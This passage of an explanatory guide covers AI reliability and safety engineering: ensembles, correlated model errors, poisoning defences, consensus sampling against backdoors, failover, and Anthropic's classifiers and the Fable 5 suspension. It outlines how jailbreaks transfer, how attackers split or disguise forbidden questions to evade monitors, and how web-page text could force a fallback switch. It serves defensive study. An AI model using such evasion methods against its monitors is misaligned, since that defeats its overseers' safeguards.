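Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority result. The hope was that the teams would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one.

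Knight and Leveson tested that hope by asking 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

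Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so studying in different places didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

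The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote versions of it had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. It is also very difficult to show that versions are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

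AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) generated programs using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, with 23 models in all. On average, groups of three versions were more reliable than single programs. This fits the arithmetic above, in which voting is still more reliable than a single model when half the errors are shared.

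### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

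Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models can both choose the correct answer and be counted as making the same error. But this would have to happen on very many questions to explain the whole gap.

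Shared errors make models less reliable at checking each other's answers, as well as at voting on them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimates were especially large for models from the grader's own company.

When every model in a vote is wrong, no choice among their answers can be right, so the share of questions on which this happens is the most important figure for a vote. Chen (2026) measured this share for 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Predictions based on the correlations between pairs of models were only 2.1% to 2.3%.

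Pairwise figures can miss a cause that affects the whole group, like the shared 5% in the worked example. The estimate is rough because there are only 17 such problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. Chen asked models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Every model got the same ten questions wrong without options, but there were no such questions when options were given. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests probably hide some of the gaps in knowledge that models share, so these tests may make an ensemble look safer than it would be when writing code or free text.

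Voting can even give worse answers than the best single model. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored ten percentage points below the group's best member on a hard test and two points below on an easier one, because weak members outvoted strong ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

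An ensemble may be worth using for resilience even if it is less accurate than its best model. An operator may want several models in case an attacker or a bad update disables the best one, and might accept losing a few points of accuracy for that protection. The protection is worth much less if the attack that defeats the best model also defeats the others.

### Why attacks transfer between models

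An attack transfers when an input designed to fool one model also fools another. This happens because separately trained models come to rely on many of the same patterns, including those that attackers exploit. Competing companies train on much of the same public text and code, and training strengthens whatever patterns in the data help predict the right answer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives this explanation for jailbreaks, based on experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

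For example, the 100-input model from the last section has weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and a total of 0.5 for a picture of a cat, and shifting every input by a little over 0.05 in the harmful direction makes the total negative. Suppose a second model also has weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and a total of 0.5, and its weights have the same sign as the first model's on 80 of the 100 inputs. The attack on the first model lowers the second model's total through those 80 inputs and raises it through the other 20, which has the same net effect as lowering it through 60 inputs. A shift of just over 0.083 therefore fools both models, even though the attacker has never seen the second.

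An attacker who can study both models does better by changing only the 80 inputs on which their signs match. A shift of just over 0.0625 is then enough, which is only 25% larger than the shift needed against one model. If the signs had matched on just 50 inputs, as expected by chance, the attacker would have needed twice the single-model shift.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found similarly small gains in real image models when the attacker knew about the defences. They combined three published detectors of adversarial images and flagged an image if any one of them did. Without the detectors, an attack on CIFAR-10 photographs needed a distortion of 0.11, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixel values. Evading all three detectors required a distortion of 0.18, which was still too small to see. Images designed to evade one detector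 also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

The team also attacked an ensemble of specialist classifiers that vote on handwritten digits. The attack needed 81% more distortion than an attack on a single classifier, but it worked on every image they tried. It made every relevant member vote for the wrong digit the attacker had chosen, so a system that abstains when its members disagree would not have detected it.

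Attacks that beat a strong language model often work on other models too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public contest, reports that 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when retested on the other models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. An operator who adds weaker models to a strong one therefore gets little extra protection from an attacker who can beat the strong one.

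An attack that works on one model doesn't always work on others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a gradient-guided search to find strings of text that hijack the small model Qwen3-4B. Strings tailored to single tasks succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but only 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ensemble of models from different companies may well stop such strings. It is much less likely to stop a persuasive message in ordinary language, because all these models have learned to follow instructions, and such a message exploits that.

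### A guarantee against poisoned data

Data poisoning is a better case for ensembles, because the developer controls which model sees which data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use this control to guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change a decision. With 50 models, their method works as follows:

1. The developer computes a number, called a hash, from each training example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
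2. The remainder after dividing the hash by 50 determines which of 50 groups the example joins. Since the hash depends only on the example itself, adding poison doesn't move any other example to a new group.
3. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
4. When the system is in use, all 50 models classify each input, and the most common answer wins.

An attacker who inserts one poisoned example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 31 models classify a picture as a stop sign, 14 as a speed limit sign and five as something else, so "stop" leads by 17 votes. At worst, each poisoned example turns a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After eight poisoned examples, "stop" would still win 23 to 22, but a ninth could reverse the result.

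In general, the number of insertions or deletions the system can withstand is half the lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different group.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poisoned data looks like or on whether the models' ordinary errors are independent. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker can plant them only through the training data.

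The number of poisoned images the method can withstand varies greatly between datasets. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits and 20 on German traffic signs, but only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Each member learns from a small fraction of the data, so on harder tasks the members are less accurate and the votes are closer. Splitting the data into more groups limits the damage from each poisoned example but makes every member less accurate.

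*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example in several models in a controlled way. Further gains may be limited, because this method and the one it improves on are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right and the combined models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

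This would be hard to apply to large language models. Few developers could pre-train 50 of them, and each would be trained on only a fiftieth of the data. A developer could instead fine-tune 50 copies of one pre-trained model on separate groups, which would protect against poison in the fine-tuning data. Poison in the pre-training data would still affect every copy. The guarantee also doesn't cover adversarial inputs, which can fool all the members even if nobody has tampered with their training.

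### Consensus sampling

Counting votes doesn't work for generated text or images, because they can take countless forms. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead proposes comparing the probabilities that several models give an output, and releasing it only if several of them could plausibly have produced it. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability that it would write the whole text.

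The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The system picks a model at random and has it generate a candidate answer. Every model then calculates the probability that it would have generated the same answer, and the system accepts the candidate with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the system rejects the candidate, it tries again. After R unsuccessful rounds, it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

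Suppose an operator combines three models and assumes that two are safe. If the models give a harmless answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the system divides the average of the two lowest (0.025) by the average of all three (0.03), and accepts the answer with the resulting probability of 83%. If the third model has a backdoor and gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.3, while the other two give it one in a million, the average of all three is about 0.1, so the system accepts the harmful answer about once in 100,000 times.

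Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds the system allows. If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm on some prompt, a system that allows four rounds has at most a four-in-a-million chance. This holds without anyone having to define or recognise harm, which is valuable because some harms, such as messages hidden in pictures, can be impossible to detect by inspection.

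The safety bound holds only if enough of the models are safe, an assumption that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is neither trivial nor automatically justified. The assumption is more reasonable for backdoors than for jailbreaks. In the three-model example, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two models, whereas a single jailbreak may work on all three. The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk can add up over repeated use.

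The drawback of this protection is that the system sometimes gives no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is how closely their probabilities for the same outputs match, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, which is 66% for four rounds and 12% for 20. But going from four rounds to 20 also makes the upper limit on risk five times as high.

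In a small test with 30 image prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would release a credit card number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the conditions were favourable, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

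Two different language models may overlap very little on a long answer because it can be worded in so many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains and uses the record of rejected candidates to identify unsafe models. But a system that must always answer can't abstain when its models disagree, even though abstaining is often the safest option.

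### Choosing the members and paying for them

Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers deliberately look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. An operator combining AI models can do some of this by choosing models with different developers, architectures and, where the developers disclose it, training data. But buying from different companies removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. On the leaderboard of 349 models that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on errors by only about seven percentage points, from a baseline of around 40%, and sharing an architecture had about the same effect.

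Operators may do better to choose an ensemble's members by how they behave. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) mapped 82 models by how similar their responses were to a set of prompts. Defences transferred better between a model and its closest neighbour on the map than between models from the same provider. The study didn't test ensembles, but the result suggests that sharing a provider is a poor guide to how similar two models are. Operators could run their own attacks and difficult cases on each candidate and count how often the candidates fail on the same ones.

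The combined models should also be about equally good. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average, although the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a maths test. Closely related models can dominate the vote, for example when three of five come from one family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends giving each family a single vote.

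Running three large models of similar size takes about three times as much computing power as running one. The delay depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each model independently answers within two seconds 95% of the time. All three will answer in that time only 86% of the time, but at least two will 99% of the time, so a system that acts as soon as two models agree may be quicker than a single model. A checker adds delay because it has to wait for the answer it checks. Consensus sampling can also add delay because it may generate and score many candidates before it releases one.

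A bank could save money by running one model on every payment and the others only on large payments, but thieves who discover the threshold can keep their transfers below it.

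## How does automatic failover to a trusted model work?

Failover moves requests from a failing or suspect model to another one without waiting for a person to decide. An ensemble runs several models on every request, whereas failover usually runs the second model only after something goes wrong with the first. Failover therefore uses less compute, but the operator has to define in advance what counts as going wrong.

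A failover system has four parts. A monitor measures something about the main model, such as how quickly it answers or whether its answers look dangerous. A switching rule sets the threshold at which the system changes models. A fallback model then takes over, and a second rule determines when the main model may resume.

A fault in any one part can make the others useless. The monitor may miss the problem, the rule may trigger the switch too late, or the fallback model may have the same flaw as the main one. If the system uses the same threshold for leaving the main model and returning to it, a measurement that hovers around that threshold will send users back and forth between the two models. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring stronger evidence before switching back, such as ten minutes of normal measurements.

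### Outages and bad behaviour

An outage is easy to detect. A small program, called a health check, sends the model a short request every few seconds and records a failure if no answer arrives within a time limit. One late answer may only be a brief delay, so the system often waits for several failures in a row before switching to the trusted model. If it checks every ten seconds and switches after three failures, the switch happens 20 to 30 seconds after the model stops, plus the time limit on the last check.

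The programmer Simon Willison ran a simple check of this kind in June 2026, when he expected Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5. His script sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute (Willison, 2026). The 37th attempt returned an error message saying that Fable 5 was unavailable and recommending another model, Opus 4.8. A company whose software ran the same check could have switched to Opus 4.8 within a minute or so.

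The same check can't detect bad behaviour, because a model that attackers have learned to jailbreak still answers "hi" normally. To catch a jailbreak, the monitor has to evaluate the content of a request or an answer, and it can miss a real jailbreak or flag a harmless exchange.

Outages and jailbreaks call for different fallback models. An identical copy on another machine is ideal after an outage but useless against a jailbreak. To handle a jailbreak, the operator needs a model that behaves differently or can do less damage. A monitor that judges content can divert a single suspicious request to the fallback while every other user stays on the main model.

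### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and industrial machines have used failover to guard against bad behaviour for decades. Their best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which, according to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Normally, a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in a state from which the simple one couldn't recover.

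Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two programs that sort lists, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes much less time than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong result or exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct.

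For a moving machine, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to make an easier check, which is whether the simple controller could still take over safely after the machine carries out the command. If it might not be able to, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise, the module accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is correct.

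*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if it is admissible and the simple controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Because machines have inertia, a state can be admissible without being recoverable.

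Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a wall at its top speed of 4 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. When it is 3 metres from the wall, its state is still admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. If the decision module checks the robot's position every half-second, the robot can travel 2 metres between checks, so the module has to apply the brakes at the first check that finds the robot within 6 metres of the wall. In general, engineers shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the machine's state can move between two checks, and the module switches when the machine leaves the smaller region.

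The decision module can also return control to the complex controller once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

Real aircraft use the same idea. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose safety controller keeps aircraft from flying into the ground with a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is new and sophisticated. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

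Simplex takes a different approach from N-version programming, which relies on differences between programs of similar complexity. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, summarises the argument that reliability depends less on how diverse the versions are than on having one simple, dependable core that can perform the critical functions.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design's guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on the same operating system, a fault in that system can crash the simple controller or the decision module and remove the protection. The guarantee also requires engineers to know the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching checks become conservative when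 the mathematical conditions behind them are restrictive, so the system gives up performance it could safely have used.

Some later designs relax the requirement that engineers verify the simple controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks while the system is running. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, which provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This design is closer to an AI company's situation, because the company can't verify its fallback model either. But the checks still require a precise definition of a collision.

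### Why language models have no such boundary

The robot's recoverable region can be calculated from its position, its speed and the strength of its brakes. Nobody has comparable measurements for a conversation, and no equation predicts how many more messages it will take before a conversation becomes dangerous. The same explanation of a software flaw may help a defender repair it and an attacker exploit it, and several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one.

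Attackers exploit this vagueness by spreading out the harmful content so that it never appears all in one place. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks on Anthropic's models. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the attacker gets the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looks harmless to a monitor that doesn't have the question. Anthropic responded with a monitor that checks the answer together with the question. Some disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

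Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" that has the same purpose as the robot's extra 2 metres. The monitor deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. The robot's margin can be calculated from its speed and the interval between checks, but Anthropic has to choose its margin by testing and judgement, and may discover that it is too narrow only when an attack gets through.

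Some uses of language models are close to Sha's sorting example. A company might use a model to extract the amounts from invoices, check that they add up to the printed total, and send any invoice that fails to a slower program or a clerk. This works because the check is simple and exact, but there is no such check for whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

### The arithmetic of failover

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, assume that the main model would comply with any harmful request that reaches it.

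The monitor flags 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. The system therefore diverts 10,094 requests to the fallback model, and 99% of them are harmless. Any fairly accurate monitor will flag mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough.

The protection then depends on how the fallback model answers the 95 harmful requests. If it gives harmful help on a share s of them, the total number of harmful answers is 5 + 95s.

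| Share of caught requests on which the fallback fails (s) | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 100 |

When s is 1, the failover prevents no harmful answers, and almost 10,000 people with harmless requests get a different and perhaps weaker model. A better monitor hardly helps if the fallback is poor. With s at 0.5, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% reduces the harmful answers only from 52.5 to 50.5. Keeping the catch rate at 95% and lowering s to 0.1 would reduce them to 14.5.

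An operator could instead refuse every flagged request, which makes s zero but leaves 9,999 harmless requests unanswered. An operator who uses failover accepts some risk to answer those requests. The risk may be small if the fallback model is much less capable, since its harmful answers will do less damage.

The 95% is also an average over requests, and attackers can reword a request and try again, as they can against a hardened model.

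### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published test results for the monitors it uses to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both kinds, which other programs translate, rephrase and combine with known jailbreaks. The developers train two safety classifiers on these examples. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

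The team first tested a very strict prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it too strict for practical use.

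One participant seemed to have succeeded because an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. In failover terms, the monitor detected the problem, but the system was late to switch.

A later version of the classifiers was much more practical. In an automated test with chemical weapons questions, the protected model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computing power. The 0.38% is rough, since it corresponds to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues also found that false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The 95% comes from a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the classifiers would probably do better.

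The next generation saves money by examining most requests only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues score every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on activations the main model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, a small language model, and the system combines the two scores to decide. The two work better together than two language-model classifiers would, because their scores are less closely correlated.

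In December 2025, the team ran this system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. That is about 500 in a million, compared with about 10,000 in the example above.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
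| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the numbers of vulnerabilities are too small to show clearly that the newest system is more secure than the two middle ones. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the system in the third row, the expected number of vulnerabilities found in 198,000 queries would be about 1.7, and testers found one. Experts outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

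These vulnerability counts include only attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, so they leave out smaller leaks and aren't catch rates. All the figures come from Anthropic's own staff, and the classifiers in these tests refused flagged requests instead of sending them to another model.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier checks for a topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack. The disadvantage is that the second tier then also has to check harmless conversations on that topic, such as students' questions about biology homework.

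### How Claude Fable 5 switched models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was available to the general public and used classifiers of this kind to trigger failover. The classifiers, which were separate from the model, checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would be notified.

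Opus 4.8 was a suitable fallback because it was weaker. It lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Boeing 777's designers, by contrast, could rely on control laws with a long record of correct behaviour.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, but the rate varied widely by subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected figures from independent evaluators. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 switched to the fallback model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another evaluator, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many of these switches were deliberate,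 because Anthropic had decided to divert most requests about biology and chemistry for the time being, but the questions in such tests are generally harmless.

Failover can produce far more correct answers than refusal. In the same tests, Vals AI recorded 93.18% correct answers on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 took over the flagged ones, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. The difference, about 38% of all the questions, is the share that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place.

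In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, but developers who used the model through its programming interface received a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. An operator investigating a bad answer also needs to know which model produced it.

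Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed at the time that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

### The suspension of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. These export controls came from the Department of Commerce, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic says it received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Willison lost access at 9:59 pm.

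The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who described the bypass in more detail. Anthropic had shown her a copy of the White House's report on it, and she said the company wasn't paying her. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted ones. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review but complied when they asked for repairs instead. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, through a manual process with several steps.

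The suspension had a legal cause, but for customers it was an outage of two models at once. A company that used Mythos 5 with Fable 5 as its fallback would have lost both within hours. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the US use of export controls on advanced AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Operators preparing for such orders may need a fallback from another developer, perhaps in another country.

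### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic considered the finding minor, describing it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) as a narrow potential jailbreak. It argued that recalling models for such findings would essentially stop all releases by leading developers. After further tests, it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

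The government's side is harder to assess because Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) connects the concern to the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Willison also quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might settle the matter, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

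The argument for caution is reasonable, whatever the officials' motives. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model behind safeguards. If a fairly simple change of wording gets past those safeguards in a harmless case, another might do so in a dangerous one. Anthropic answers that it designed its margin for this, and that the bypass reached only routine defensive work inside the margin.

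Moussouris objected to treating the result as a jailbreak. She thinks finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders, and that a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Her criticism supports Anthropic's reading of the report, though Anthropic had given her the document. The claim that older models could reproduce the results rests on Anthropic's own tests.

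### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained on the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Mitchell attributes both the 99% figure and the researchers' opinion to Anthropic, and his report doesn't independently confirm either.

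The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce Amazon's results, so for this technique, s in the formula above could be close to 1. The real share may be lower, because Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 can reproduce the results, not how often it does so when it receives a flagged request. Still, blocking the technique on Fable 5 prevents little harm if the finding was as minor as Anthropic maintains, and Opus 4.8 is the wrong fallback if it was serious. The fallback makes much more sense for attacks that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could carry out.

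The rerouting may have been a considerable problem for programmers. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports a test by the benchmark project BridgeMind on the day after the return. Of 12 debugging tasks, the system rerouted nine to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero because Fable 5 hadn't completed them, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The test was tiny, and a user would still have received an answer from Opus 4.8, but nine in 12 is far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic cited at the launch.

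Anthropic kept the same fallback for its later model Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a probe checks the model's activations on every request and a second model reviews whatever the probe flags, much as in the system of Cunningham and colleagues. Exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks go to Opus 4.8, but this happens less often than with Fable 5. The monitor now covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools, any of which can trigger a switch.

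This wide coverage makes it harder to hide an attack in a document, but it may also let outsiders choose which model a user gets. Someone could put text about hacking on a web page to make an AI agent that reads it switch to Opus 4.8. The weaker model is safer in the hands of a malicious user, but Anthropic's browser tests showed that a malicious web page can hijack it much more easily than it can Opus 5. Operators therefore need to test the fallback model against every kind of attack the main model faces, not only the kind that triggers the switch.

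## When is a backup of a model enough?

A backup is enough to recover from a fault if the operator stored it before the fault arose and still has everything needed to run it. Failover quickly puts another model into service, but the operator eventually has to repair or replace the first one, and restoring a stored version is usually the cheapest way to do that. According to AI News, the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires recovery plans tailored to attacks on AI, so that an operator can restore a "known good state". It is often hard to tell which stored state, if any, is good.

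### What a backup has to contain

Restoring the weights alone rarely brings back a system's behaviour. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into the model, its prompt and policies, its memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on what it may do. A usable backup therefore needs matching copies of several of these parts.

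| Part | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights | They hold what the model learned in training. |
| Tokenizer | It splits text into numbered tokens. With a different numbering, the model might receive the number for "dog" when the user typed "cat". |
| System prompt | It holds the standing instructions, which can change the tone and refusals of the same weights. |
| Filter and routing settings | They determine which requests the system blocks and which model answers the rest. A threshold tuned for one model may be wrong for another. |
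| Tool interfaces | If a calendar now expects dates in a new format, an older model's requests to it may fail. |
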